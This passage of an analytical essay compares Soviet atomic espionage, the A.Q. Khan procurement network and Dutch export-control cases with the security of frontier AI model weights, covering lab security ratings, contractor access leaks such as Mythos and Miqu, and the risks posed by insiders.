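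In the summer of 1949, no Soviet spies at Los Alamos had been publicly identified, although some had worked there during the war. The absence of a confirmed theft of closed weights is similarly weak evidence that none has occurred.

### How much time the spies saved

The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was a close copy of the American plutonium bomb, so the spies clearly helped. Historians disagree about when the Soviet Union would have had a bomb without them.

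The US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), a history based largely on Soviet sources, thought that the country could have built a bomb on its own by 1951 or 1952. That implies espionage saved it about two years, perhaps three.

Holloway's estimate is fairly low because he did not think the design was holding the Soviet programme back. Soviet physicists were very good, and even a country with perfect drawings still has to make the plutonium. The Soviet Union had mined little uranium by 1945. It started its first production reactor in June 1948 and had enough plutonium for a bomb about a year later. Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, estimated that uranium Soviet teams found in Germany in 1945 had saved about a year. That uranium may therefore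 have saved at least half as much time as the whole espionage effort.

The programme's handling of the stolen papers also reduced their value. Lavrenty Beria, the former secret police chief who ran the programme from August 1945, trusted neither the spies nor the scientists. Only Kurchatov and a few others saw the papers. They set problems for colleagues who did not know an answer already existed, then compared the results with the papers. This protected against false information but meant repeating much of the work.

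Yuli Khariton, the chief designer, confirmed in a 1993 article with Yuri Smirnov that the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the American one. They added that Khariton's team had its own design, lighter and about twice as powerful, which it tested in 1951. The gap between the two tests is only a rough measure of the time saved by copying. The team might have needed longer for its own design if it hadn't already built and tested a working bomb, but copying the American bomb also took effort that could have gone into that design. Khariton also had a stake in the question, since Soviet physicists and retired intelligence officers were then arguing in public over who deserved the credit.

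The spies saved the Soviet Union less time than the CIA's forecast of July 1949 would suggest. The CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb, nearly four years later than the actual test. Spies can't account for all of that error, because the CIA also knew little about Soviet uranium supplies or the scale of the programme.

The estimates mostly concern the later stages, and the value of the earliest help is harder to measure. Moscow learned from reports sent from Britain in 1941 that serious scientists considered a bomb feasible. In March 1943 Kurchatov wrote that the stolen material had "huge, inestimable significance", partly because he learned from it which approaches to pursue. Yet Stalin gave the programme the highest priority only after the Americans had destroyed Hiroshima, which was public knowledge.

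### What AI companies can withstand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs. SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop states. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully" at SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its request for comment.

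Anthropic's objection is reasonable, but it does not show that the rating is too low. An outside reviewer cannot see all of a company's defences or all of its mistakes. It also makes little difference to a state attacker whether a company is just above or just below SL3. Anthropic itself provides better evidence on whether the companies could stop a state. When it introduced stricter security with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described the measures as protecting the weights against non-state threats. In a risk report published in August 2026, it put sophisticated insiders "out of scope" for its safeguards, along with state hackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. It added that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could meet that standard, though Faisal notes that it says it is investing heavily to get there.

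Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass, who passed on secrets from Los Alamos, would probably all count as sophisticated insiders, the category that Anthropic leaves out. Each had authorised access and the backing of a foreign intelligence service.

Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on that report, lists the company's reasons. Developers keep adding computing capacity from providers with uneven security, which gives attackers more places to try. Models are improving faster than defences. And as developers check their customers more carefully and make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive to anyone who wants a model without its safeguards.

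Rosen thinks better protection would require the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control over their suppliers and restrict what employees can see. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, points out that these measures could slow model development. Oppenheimer made the same objection, but Groves had no nearby competitor that might refuse to slow down. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do a lot more and "should frankly be required to".

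### A break-in by three researchers

On 25 July 2026, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) quotes the firm's description of the result. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that the three researchers worked with Anthropic's Claude and said the break-in took them less than 72 hours.

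An employee's ChatGPT account is far removed from the weights, and the break-in does not show that Hacktron could have reached them from there. The break-in is more worrying for algorithmic secrets, because staff may well discuss unreleased work with ChatGPT. In 2023, an intruder similarly read an internal OpenAI forum without reaching the systems that held the code, according to Digital Trends.

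The case also raises a difficulty for RAND's attacker classes. Three people working for three days is about the effort of OC2, the opportunistic professional. If a model can do much of a specialist's work, a group that RAND would have placed in that class in 2024 may now be able to do what once took a criminal syndicate. States, further up the scale, should likewise be able to run more major operations a year than before. Defenders can use the same models, but they have to find and repair every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one or two.

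### Hiring from the intelligence services

AI companies have started to recruit people who used to catch spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises an earlier Financial Times investigation. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put Aristedes Mahairas, an FBI veteran of nearly 24 years, in charge of corporate security. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, sits on its board. OpenAI has also closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence services for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

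The companies have some reason for this. Constantin mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room and a Russian whom prosecutors have charged with stalking employees of Palantir, an American data company. Anthropic disclosed before its stock market listing in November 2026 that people using false identities had applied for jobs there, and that it expected more to try. It also warned investors that state-backed actors could pressure employees after they joined. Ordinary vetting would be little help against that, because it covers a person's life before the job.

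Former intelligence officers bring a company their experience but not the legal powers they once had. Even the Army, which censored the mail at Los Alamos and could post a suspect soldier elsewhere, caught none of the spies while they worked there. The clue that exposed Fuchs came from foreign cables that only a government could collect and decode. A company would similarly depend on an intelligence service to notice a theft and be willing to disclose it. Rosen has called for the US government to share classified threat assessments with AI developers, which would help with disclosure.

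### Couriers and remote copying

Soviet intelligence had to move its stolen papers by hand, which was slow and unreliable. When Fuchs left New York for Los Alamos in August 1944, Gold lost touch with him for about six months. Each courier was also someone the FBI could find and question. A hacker working from abroad can avoid these problems. The victim may never learn the hacker's name, and a government that ordered the theft will not extradite the hacker.

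Remote theft is vulnerable because terabytes have to cross a network that the developer controls. Fuchs could carry the essentials of a bomb in an envelope or in his head, and an algorithmic secret can leave the same way. A state that wants the weights could also use an employee to help its hackers get in. The NSA now warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later, much as American codebreakers in the Venona project worked on cables that were years old. If any of that data came from AI companies, a theft may already have begun, even if no one can yet read what was taken.

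### One wartime project and several companies

A single government ran the Manhattan Project and could decide how much to spend on secrecy. Several companies develop frontier AI, and they compete for staff and customers. A state that wants a leading model can try all of them and needs to succeed only once, so weak security at one company may limit how much the others' spending protects the country. Dividing the work among companies does limit the loss from any one theft. A spy at OpenAI would not automatically learn what Google DeepMind knows, whereas Los Alamos brought the whole bomb together in one place.

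Motives have also changed. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass all sympathised with communism, and spying for the Soviet Union was easier to justify once it became an ally against Germany in 1941. No foreign government appeals to AI researchers in that way today. But Hall also believed that no one country should control such a powerful technology. Someone who believes that no one country or company should control AI could be tempted to spy for a rival state they do not admire. No publicly known AI case has involved this motive.

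### What a few months are worth

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed four years later. Holloway estimates that it would have taken the Soviet Union six or seven years without espionage. The American lead in AI is much shorter. In June 2026, Nickel and Miller wrote in *'It's a hurricane warning'* that the United States had at most six to 12 months before China could compete with its most advanced models.

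On those figures, one theft of weights could save China a year at most, and less if the model was already a few months old. But the benefit would come almost immediately. Beria's scientists had to repeat the work in stolen papers to check it, and they also had to wait for plutonium. A thief can test a stolen model by running it, and a state that already has enough suitable chips to do that has no comparable wait, though it would need many more chips to use the model on a large scale.

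A single stolen copy of the weights also goes out of date as the developer trains the next model, so a state would do better with an agent who stays in place. Fuchs passed on information for more than seven years, and he was more useful because he had followed the work from enrichment to the finished bomb. A long-serving agent in an AI company could report each new training method as it appeared, which might keep a rival close behind for years.

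A few months could be enough if the stolen secret had an immediate use. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Faisal observes that anyone who stole those discoveries could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive Western data. Such a discovery would be a mathematical result rather than a weights file or a training method, and it could be short enough to carry out of a building on paper. It would be most valuable before governments and companies replaced the encryption it could break.

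## Brokers, contractors and partners who hold access

A government that cannot steal a technology may be able to buy it through an intermediary, either a broker or a contractor. A broker knows, at least roughly, what the customer is building and earns money by finding firms that can make the parts. A contractor machines a part, stores a crate or tests a product for a fee, and may know nothing beyond the order. Fear of prison might stop a broker. An honest contractor would stop too, but only after someone told it what the work was for.

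Khan's network used both kinds. Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) reported what detectives had learned from the network's manager and from a factory near Kuala Lumpur. *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), from the UN's nuclear inspectorate, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the agency's findings on Libya's purchases. *Nuclear Black Markets* (2007), a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), covers all the known customers.

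### From buying to selling

Khan's suppliers first worked for Pakistan. After returning from the Netherlands, he ran Pakistan's enrichment laboratory, later named Khan Research Laboratories (KRL), and bought what it needed through engineers and traders in Europe, some of whom he had known in the Netherlands. In the 1980s KRL began to replace its first centrifuges with a better type, which left Khan with surplus machines and suppliers who were happy to keep selling. He also ordered many more parts than Pakistan needed, and according to IISS nobody questioned it.

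The first known sale was to Iran. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* (2009), an online copy of the dossier's chapter on Khan's exports, describes meetings in Dubai in 1987. Iranian officials reportedly met S. Mohamed Farouq, who ran a computer trading company called SMB, and his Sri Lankan nephew, B. S. A. Tahir. The sellers offered a one-page handwritten list of items, from a sample centrifuge to the materials for 2,000 centrifuges. Iran spent about $3 million. It did not buy everything on the list, because Khan had also told the Iranians who his suppliers were and they preferred to approach some of them directly.

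Iran came back in 1993 and bought parts for 500 centrifuges. Tahir told the Malaysian police he had shipped two containers of used machines from Dubai, and that the Iranians had paid about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases. He also said he had started working for Khan only in 1994 or 1995. The dossier puts him at the Dubai meetings seven years earlier, so he may have been playing down his role.

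In 1990 someone acting for Khan offered Iraq enrichment technology and a bomb design, for $5 million in advance and a 10 per cent commission on everything Iraq bought. Inspectors found the offer in 1995 among papers that Hussein Kamel led them to after he defected. Iraq's nuclear chief had wanted to explore it but suspected a trap by a Western intelligence service, and the Gulf War ended the matter.

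North Korea received about two dozen centrifuges in the late 1990s, along with drawings and coaching. Khan and his Pakistani colleagues handled this themselves, apparently without the foreign middlemen. The goods probably travelled on Pakistani air force planes or aircraft chartered through the air force.

### Libya's order

The sale to Libya was much larger. Tahir and the dossier both date the first contact to 1997, but the IAEA, which had more information by 2008, traced it to January 1984, when Khan met a senior Libyan official and offered to sell centrifuge technology. The official thought it was beyond Libya's means and skills. But Libya bought some information from Khan between 1989 and 1991, and afterwards felt it had overpaid.

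At the time of the 1984 meeting, KRL was still at an early stage with its better centrifuge, so clearing surplus stock can't have been Khan's only reason for starting to export. The meeting also weakens the dossier's cautious suggestion that Libya approached Khan rather than the other way round.

Libya renewed contact in 1995. Two years later it received 20 complete centrifuges of the older type and most of the parts for 200 more. In September 2000 it received two of the newer type as samples. It then ordered 5,000 more, and later raised the order to 10,000, with all the equipment to connect and run them. One centrifuge has about 100 parts, so the network had to find or make about a million. The parts began to arrive in large quantities in December 2002.

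The United States estimated that Libya paid at least $100 million. According to Daniel Salisbury's RUSI commentary *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), the CIA put that figure to the Libyans, who replied that they had thought the price was $200 million. The contract covered 20 tonnes of uranium gas and 10,000 centrifuges. Libya received less than two tonnes of the gas and none of the rotating parts the centrifuges needed to work.

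### Who did what

Khan supplied the designs, the sample machines and the contacts. Tahir ran the business side from Dubai. He had taken over SMB in 1985 and got to know Khan by selling air conditioners to KRL. He went with Khan to meet the Libyans in Istanbul, Casablanca and Dubai, placed orders with workshops and arranged the onward shipping. In March 2001 Pakistan's government removed Khan from KRL because he had resisted its attempts to control his foreign dealings. He then moved his own operations to Dubai too.

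The Tinners were a Swiss family of engineers. Friedrich Tinner had dealt with Khan since the 1980s, and according to the Malaysian police, he arranged for several European companies to make centrifuge parts and for the parts to be sent to Dubai. His son Marco owned a company through which the Malaysian factory imported machine tools. His other son, Urs, worked at the factory. The family also kept digital copies of designs.

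Many firms shared the rest of the work. Two Turkish workshops, one of them partly owned by Khan's Dutch friend Henk Slebos, assembled electrical equipment from European parts. In Dubai in 1999, Tahir offered Gerhard Wisser, a German living in South Africa, a commission to arrange the manufacture of "certain pipe-work systems". Wisser brought in Johan Meyer, whose South African company built a steel structure for feeding uranium gas into the centrifuges and drawing it off. It filled 11 shipping containers and was worth an estimated $33 million. Wisser and Meyer had both worked for South Africa's nuclear weapons programme, so they were well placed to recognise what the structure was for.

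In the speech *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks*, the dossier's editor, Fitzpatrick (2007), counts at least 30 foreign companies and middlemen who did deals with Khan. It is much harder to say how many of them knew the purpose. The police report names several Europeans largely on the word of Tahir, who had every reason to spread the blame. Tahir said that one of them, the British businessman Peter Griffin, had planned a workshop in Libya. Griffin denied any wrongdoing and, as of 2007, had not been charged. Selim Alguadis, who ran one of the Turkish workshops, said he had not known that his goods were going to Libya.

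### The factory in Malaysia

Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE), a subsidiary of a Malaysian oil and gas services company, had about 30 permanent staff and made precision parts for cars and the petroleum industry. In 2001 Tahir, whose wife was Malaysian, brought SCOPE an order worth 13 million ringgit (about $3.5 million), which he said was for the oil and gas business in Dubai. Urs Tinner joined as technical consultant in April 2002 and set up the machines. Between December 2002 and August 2003 the factory sent four shipments to Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted Libya-bound parts from the last shipment, and the network collapsed soon afterwards.

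The Inspector General of Police concluded that SCOPE's managers had believed the order was legitimate. The company made only 14 of the roughly 100 types of parts in a centrifuge, and none of the rotating ones. Tinner took his drawings back whenever a part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets, and the staff thought that was reasonable. The company's records showed only a customer in Dubai.

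The best evidence for SCOPE's innocence is that specialists also struggled to identify the seized parts. The police showed photographs of them to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board and its nuclear research institute. The experts knew what the inquiry was about but still found it hard to say for certain that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The licensing board wrote that the parts could fit many industrial or household devices, and that nobody could identify their use without seeing much more of the assembly.

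There is reason to be cautious about the police report, though. The police were investigating a group in which the prime minister's son was a major shareholder, and they spent much of the report arguing that Malaysia had broken no rules and that Europeans were to blame. Tahir later said that two senior people at the parent company had known where the parts were going, which the company denied. The United States imposed sanctions on its chief executive in 2009 and lifted them in 2011. The finding about the shop floor is more convincing than the one about the boardroom, because it doesn't depend on anyone's word about what they were told.

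SCOPE shows how dividing the work hid its purpose from each participant. The IAEA lists 13 countries from which parts and equipment came. A workshop in any of them saw only a few components, a plausible explanation and an address in Dubai. Recognizing that the parts were for an enrichment plant required comparing orders across several countries, which Khan and Tahir could do but no export control office could.

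This arrangement also created a problem for the network, because nobody outside the centre understood the product well enough to correct a mistake or notice a gap. The South African company considered making rotors but decided against it, either because of the price or because it could not get the metal. The network also looked at Dubai, Turkey and Malaysia, then left the job to a new workshop in Libya, the country with the least experience.

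### How much Pakistan's government knew

Khan told Pakistanis on television in February 2004 that the sales were "invariably initiated at my behest", according to the Acronym Institute. Pakistan's government has maintained that he acted for personal gain and that neither its civilian nor its military leaders knew. Most people outside Pakistan doubt some of this account, but they disagree about which parts.

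Christopher Clary, an American scholar who studied how Pakistan organised and supervised its weapons laboratories, called the network "the most severe loss of control over nuclear technology ever" in a 2005 thesis quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). On this view, the state built a secret purchasing organisation, and part of it then escaped supervision. The opposing view is that Khan was a front for deals the army wanted. IISS thinks he acted mostly on his own initiative and that the state's involvement varied by customer. It rejects both the official story and the idea that he was always following orders.

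Khan's dealings with North Korea are the strongest evidence that the Pakistani state knew about his transfers. Pakistan was buying missiles from North Korea at the time, military aircraft were flying between the two countries, and the army had dominated nuclear policy since 1977. In 1996 Pakistan's foreign reserves covered only three weeks of imports, so it had a reason to pay in technology. A North Korean defector said the two governments agreed that summer to trade missiles for nuclear technology. No evidence has appeared that North Korea paid Khan himself, and Pakistan would surely have publicised such evidence if it had any.

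Pakistan says it paid $210 million in cash for the missiles. *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan* finds that price plausible, since Pakistan was importing over $800 million of arms a year. The missile flights could also have carried hidden cargo without the army's approval. In 2000, Pakistani intelligence officers acting on a foreign tip searched a plane bound for North Korea for "irregular cargo" and found nothing, apparently because someone had warned Khan. If so, some officials were trying to catch Khan while at least one was helping him, which doesn't fit well with either the view that he was a rogue scientist or the view that he was carrying out state policy.

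Suspicion over the transfers to Iran has centred on General Mirza Aslam Beg, the army chief from 1988 to 1991, who openly favoured an alliance with Tehran. Two American officials said that he threatened to give Iran nuclear technology if Washington cut off arms sales. Beg denies authorising any transfer, and no order to Khan has come to light. The first deal was also made before his tenure, in 1987 under General Zia ul-Haq. Zia's aides said he had told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians and give them nothing substantial.

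Of Khan's sales, the one to Libya looks most like private business. Pakistan had no military ties with Libya that would explain it, and most of the deliveries came after Khan had lost his post. By then Pakistan was an American ally against al-Qaeda, and $100 million would have been little reward for the risk. The network also supplied most of a bomb design in a bag from an Islamabad dry cleaner, and a government selling its most sensitive secret would probably have taken more care.

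Clary's account therefore fits Libya well and North Korea less well. It does explain how the sales could last so long. KRL's security staff reported to Khan, and their job was to protect his purchases from foreign spies. For years only the president had the authority to question what he imported or exported. Pakistan had given him this freedom so that he could evade other countries' controls on its behalf, but it also allowed him to evade Pakistan's own controls.

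IISS distinguishes officials who ordered a sale from those who were complicit because they knew of it and let it pass. More evidence might have shown who ordered sales and who only allowed them, but Pakistan never published Khan's written confession or let foreign investigators question him, and he died in 2021.

### Whether removing the centre ends the network

In *Proliferation Rings* (2004), Braun and Chyba warned that developing countries had begun to supply one another with nuclear and missile technology. No single state is essential to such a ring. In *Ringing In Proliferation* (2005), the political scientist Alexander Montgomery replied that the networks looked more like a star, with Pakistan at the centre.

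Montgomery argued that Iran, North Korea and Libya had bought drawings and machines but had not cut their development times by much, because they lacked the tacit knowledge to use them. They still needed help from the one supplier that had this knowledge, which in his account was a state rather than a single scientist. He thought the best way to stop all three was to persuade that state to stop helping them, through a mixture of rewards, threats and clear limits. He was arguing against people who believed that only harsh export controls or the overthrow of governments would work.

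The IAEA found that Libya's centrifuge know-how all came from one source, while intermediaries subcontracted the manufacturing to firms in other countries. Iran admitted meeting the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999, which suggests that Iran kept needing advice.

Fitzpatrick doubts that removing the person at the centre of a network is enough to shut it down. Some middlemen set up deals without Khan, and several European firms that supplied Pakistan also supplied Iraq. Only a few of the roughly 40 people publicly identified as having worked with him were in prison by 2007. The others still had their skills and contacts and could wait for a new customer. The Malaysian police likewise described a loose network with no rigid hierarchy.

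Later events partly support both sides. No network like Khan's has appeared since, according to RUSI, and Libya's programme ended with much of the equipment still in its crates. But Pakistan's first attempt to rein Khan in, by dismissing him in 2001, did not stop his network's sales, and most of the parts for Libya's big order arrived afterwards. Iran and North Korea also continued their programmes without him. Iran has since developed at least ten models of centrifuge, and by 2007 it had built a purchasing network that IISS judged at least as large as Khan's, partly by going to the same people. Removing Khan from the centre of the network seems to have kept new customers from buying, but it came too late to stop those who already had the drawings and the suppliers' names.

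### Outsiders with access to AI models

AI developers also depend on outside firms. What these firms could leak depends on what they hold, and the usual arrangements differ a great deal:

| Outsider | What it usually holds | Could it leak a working model? | Can the developer withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The servers that store and run the weights | Yes, if someone got past the access controls | Not quickly, since the files are on the provider's machines |
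| Customer running the model itself | A full copy of the weights | Yes | No |
| Evaluator | The right to query a model, often before release | No, in most cases | Yes |
| Data-labelling firm | Sample questions, model answers and instructions for judging them | No, but it could reveal training methods | Yes, though not what its staff remember |
| Customer given early access through the developer's servers | The right to query | No, though it could use the answers for distillation | Yes |

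Weights held by a customer can leak, as Mistral's did in January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a capable language model online under the name "Miqu". Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed on X that the model was his company's. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and said that the file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an older model. Mistral had built that model on Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. Mensch did not demand that the uploader take the file down, and suggested adding an attribution instead. The damage to Mistral was small because it already had better models. A watermark may help a developer find out whose copy has leaked, but only after the file is available to anyone.

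The leak of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 involved access to the model, not the model itself. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April and withheld it from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws. More than 40 companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, could use it to find and repair such flaws, according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Cybersecurity Tool* (2026). *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, described this limited release as a way to manage misuse by keeping the model in secure partner and vendor environments.

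On the day of the announcement, a handful of people in a private Discord chat got into Mythos through one of those vendor environments. One of them worked for a contractor, Fortune (2026) reported, and the group used that person's credentials. The contractor did evaluation work for Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Bloomberg made the access public two weeks later, citing a person familiar with the group who supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

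That person said the group had used Mythos regularly but not for anything to do with cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access had extended beyond the vendor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems, The Next Web reported. Nobody has reported that the group took any weights. The group has an interest in saying its use was harmless, but Anthropic could check that claim if it kept a record of the queries. A developer has no such record of queries to a leaked copy of its model, because the copy runs on someone else's computers.

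The intruders came in through a firm that was helping to test the model, so they did not need to get past Apple or Microsoft. The published list of partners therefore understated how many organisations could let someone in. Small risks add up across such a list. If each of 40 partners had a 1 per cent chance of a leak in a year, and the chances were independent, the developer would face about a one in three chance of at least one leak. The 1 per cent is illustrative, because nobody has published a real figure.

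The chain can be longer, as it was when criminals reached Fireworks through its cloud provider. An AI developer that used such a firm would have depended on the security of its supplier's supplier, with which it had no contract.

### Parts, copies and queries

Khan's intermediaries had to assemble a product from parts, which made them hard to detect but easy to disrupt. A dishonest machinist at SCOPE could have sold drawings of 14 components, but the buyer would still have needed other parts, including the rotor, to build a centrifuge. The employee at Mistral's customer could give away the whole model. A single contractor with a copy of the weights can therefore do more damage than any one of Khan's 30 suppliers could have.

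An outsider who can only query the model is in a position closer to SCOPE's, doing useful work without ever holding the complete product. Khan and Tahir divided the work to deceive their contractors, but a developer can do so openly, and should when an evaluator or customer doesn't need the weights. This protection is limited, because query access to a model like Mythos may be most of what a criminal wants, and some outsiders, especially cloud providers, can't do their job without having the weights on their machines.

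The two fields also differ in what a contractor is likely to know. SCOPE's staff knew what they were making but not what it was for. A firm that tests an unreleased model knows that the model is valuable, but it may not know which of its own employees has shared a password. A warning about the true customer would have helped SCOPE but would not help the testing firm, which needs the same controls on its staff as the developer has on its own.

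Someone also has to check that those controls work. KRL's guards reported to Khan, so he supervised the people who might have caught him. A vendor that monitors its own access and reports its own breaches has a milder version of the same conflict, since it could lose the contract over a breach. A developer can avoid this conflict for query access by keeping the logs itself. When the weights are on a partner's machines, it has to rely largely on the partner or on an auditor the partner lets in.

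Montgomery's advice to target the centre of a network does not apply directly to model weights, because the developer is the centre and is trying to stop the technology from spreading. The developer can cut off a vendor whose staff misuse a login, if it notices the misuse. Cutting off a customer that has already leaked the weights does nothing to contain them, and anyone who downloads them can become a new supplier.

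If a partner passed a model to a foreign state, the developer's government would want to find out, before it responded, whether the partner's own government had known. Pakistan's case suggests that it might never find out. Investigators had a public confession, Libya's records and the testimony of the network's manager, but still could not establish which generals had known what.

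## Buying controlled goods and services under a false identity

The managers of SCOPE, the Malaysian factory, seem to have believed they were making parts for the oil industry. A buyer with a convincing cover story doesn't need a spy or thief, because the seller supplies the goods willingly. Pakistan equipped much of its enrichment plant this way before Khan had anything to export. The approach suits dual-use goods because most of the seller's other customers really do use them for the purpose the buyer claims.

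### How export control works

Governments control sensitive exports by requiring exporters to apply for a licence. Officials ask what the goods are, who will use them and for what purpose. The hard part is deciding which goods should need a licence.

The nuclear trigger list covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors, enrichment plants and their main parts. Exporting one of them triggers a demand for international inspection in the receiving country. The main supplier countries drew up common rules for these exports in London after India's 1974 nuclear test. By 1979 the group, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, had 15 members, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Lamont, the British energy minister, told Parliament that before exporting a listed item, each member had to obtain assurances from the buyer's government on peaceful use, inspection, physical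 protection and any later transfer to another country (Hansard).

Machine tools, electronics and strong metals were not on the trigger list, because factories everywhere use them. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors in Iraq uncovered a secret weapons programme that had relied heavily on such goods, many of them bought from Western firms. In 1992 the group agreed on a second list for dual-use goods.

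Officials often ask for an end-user statement, in which the customer names the final user and the purpose and usually promises not to resell without permission. Unless somebody checks it, the statement offers little protection against a buyer who is willing to lie about a centrifuge plant, but it does give prosecutors a specific lie to prove.

No control list can be complete, since an enrichment plant also needs ordinary valves, filters and bearings. A catch-all clause covers this gap by requiring a licence for an unlisted item when it is suspected to be for a weapons programme. The Netherlands has had one since 1996. Slijper and Mian point out that invoking the clause often amounts to refusing the licence, because officials do so only when they already suspect the buyer. The clause therefore works only if the government knows something about the customer and tells the exporter before the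 goods leave.

### Inverters from Swindon

An inverter, or frequency changer, controls an electric motor's speed by setting the frequency of the current supplied to it. Textile mills use inverters for spinning machines, and centrifuge plants use them too.

In December 1979 the Labour MP Tam Dalyell asked the government about Weargate Ltd, a small company in Swansea. He cited allegations that it was a dummy company and had bought inverters from Emerson Electric Controls in Swindon and sent them to Pakistan. Lamont, answering for the government, would not discuss individual firms, so the debate did not settle what Weargate had told Emerson or what Emerson had suspected. He said companies could legally export general-purpose items that needed no licence.

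Britain did not control exports of inverters that could drive centrifuges until 9 November 1978, so any inverters Emerson sold for Pakistan before then left the country legally. In February and March 1979, Britain extended the controls to inverter components and some equipment for making centrifuge parts. It then raised the matter with other supplier countries, and some of them had controls by the end of 1979.

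Dalyell suspected that British officials would have understood the orders sooner if the Dutch had told them about Khan. That seems right, because an order for inverters from Pakistan would look like it was for a textile mill unless officials knew that a Pakistani metallurgist had recently left a centrifuge project with a list of its suppliers. But Britain imposed its controls months before the Dutch reported the breach, so its officials must have had some other clue.

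### The tubes stopped at Schiphol

Van Doorne Transmissie (VDT), a company in Tilburg that was developing a new vehicle transmission, sent 6,200 steel tubes to Pakistan between November 1976 and September 1979. Customs officers at Schiphol airport then stopped another 300, on 10 September according to Slijper and Mian, or on the 19th according to VDT's manager. The Dutch government's report to parliament gave a total of 6,500 tubes, which presumably includes the 300 stopped at Schiphol.

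The report did not name the supplier, but a law student at Tilburg identified it as VDT in the university newspaper in 1980. The American embassy described the reaction in a cable also headed *The Khan Affair*. VDT's manager said the company had done everything openly, that anyone could order such tubes anywhere, and that it had realised it needed a licence only when customs sent the last batch back. A spokesman for the economics ministry said VDT had carried on despite spoken and written warnings. The Dutch state owned 25 per cent of VDT and later halved its stake.

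Pakistan had little need for a false identity when it ordered the tubes from VDT. The company's spokesman said the order came through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn. Slijper and Mian report that VDT's managers were convinced the tubes were for centrifuges, and that the economics ministry had known about the deal from the start.

None of this was enough for a conviction. A ministry official admitted to the Americans that steel tubing did not generally need a licence, although the ministry expected traders to recognise a possible nuclear use and apply for one. In 1984 a Dutch court acquitted VDT because nobody could prove that the tubes had been specially developed for centrifuges. The court considered Pakistan's possible use of them in centrifuges a separate matter. Under a catch-all clause, the managers' beliefs about the customer could have been the main evidence against them.

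### Three decades of Henk Slebos

Slebos had studied metallurgy with Khan at Delft. He first flew to Pakistan in late 1976, shortly after losing his job at a Urenco contractor. Early in 1977 Khan asked him to supply goods for a project to enrich uranium, supposedly for a reactor in Karachi. Slebos later told a Dutch court that he had supplied them regularly ever since. He founded his own company in 1978 and claimed to have dealt with perhaps a thousand firms across Europe.

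Slebos was an intermediary who knew where the goods were going, so the false identities were meant to deceive his suppliers. One order named a fertiliser company in Rawalpindi as the end user, and Dutch officials thought the company was buying for the nuclear programme.

Some of the people he approached worked out what he was doing. His former boss, Nico Zondag, turned down an invitation to join the business and warned the security staff at UCN. In 1982 a Dutch trader called Van Belle became suspicious of an order from Slebos for depleted uranium, the material left over from enrichment, and contacted the Israeli embassy in Brussels. The authorities stopped the cargo and arrested Van Belle, the only person to stand trial over it. His treatment probably discouraged other traders from reporting customers they had doubts about.

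Dutch inspectors warned Slebos in 1980 about three suspicious transactions. He needed the money and carried on, reckoning that he risked no more than a fine. In October 1983 customs caught him exporting an American oscilloscope, an instrument for measuring electrical signals, without a licence. A court sentenced him to a year in prison in July 1985, but a year later an appeal court reduced this to a suspended sentence of six months and a fine of 20,000 guilders, about €9,000. The judges took into account that this was his first prosecution. They also thought it unproven that the oscilloscope was for Pakistan's nuclear programme, although he had admitted supplying that programme for years.

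Slebos sometimes benefited from gaps in the list of controlled goods. In 1985 he applied for a licence to export 10,000 small steel balls of a kind used in centrifuge bearings. The economics ministry proposed adding them to the list but for some reason never did, and in April 1986 officials told him he was free to export them. They could only discourage his suppliers, as they had done with Philips and several smaller firms. Officials did block a lathe for the fertiliser company, but according to Slebos's lawyer, the company then bought two identical machines directly from Japan.

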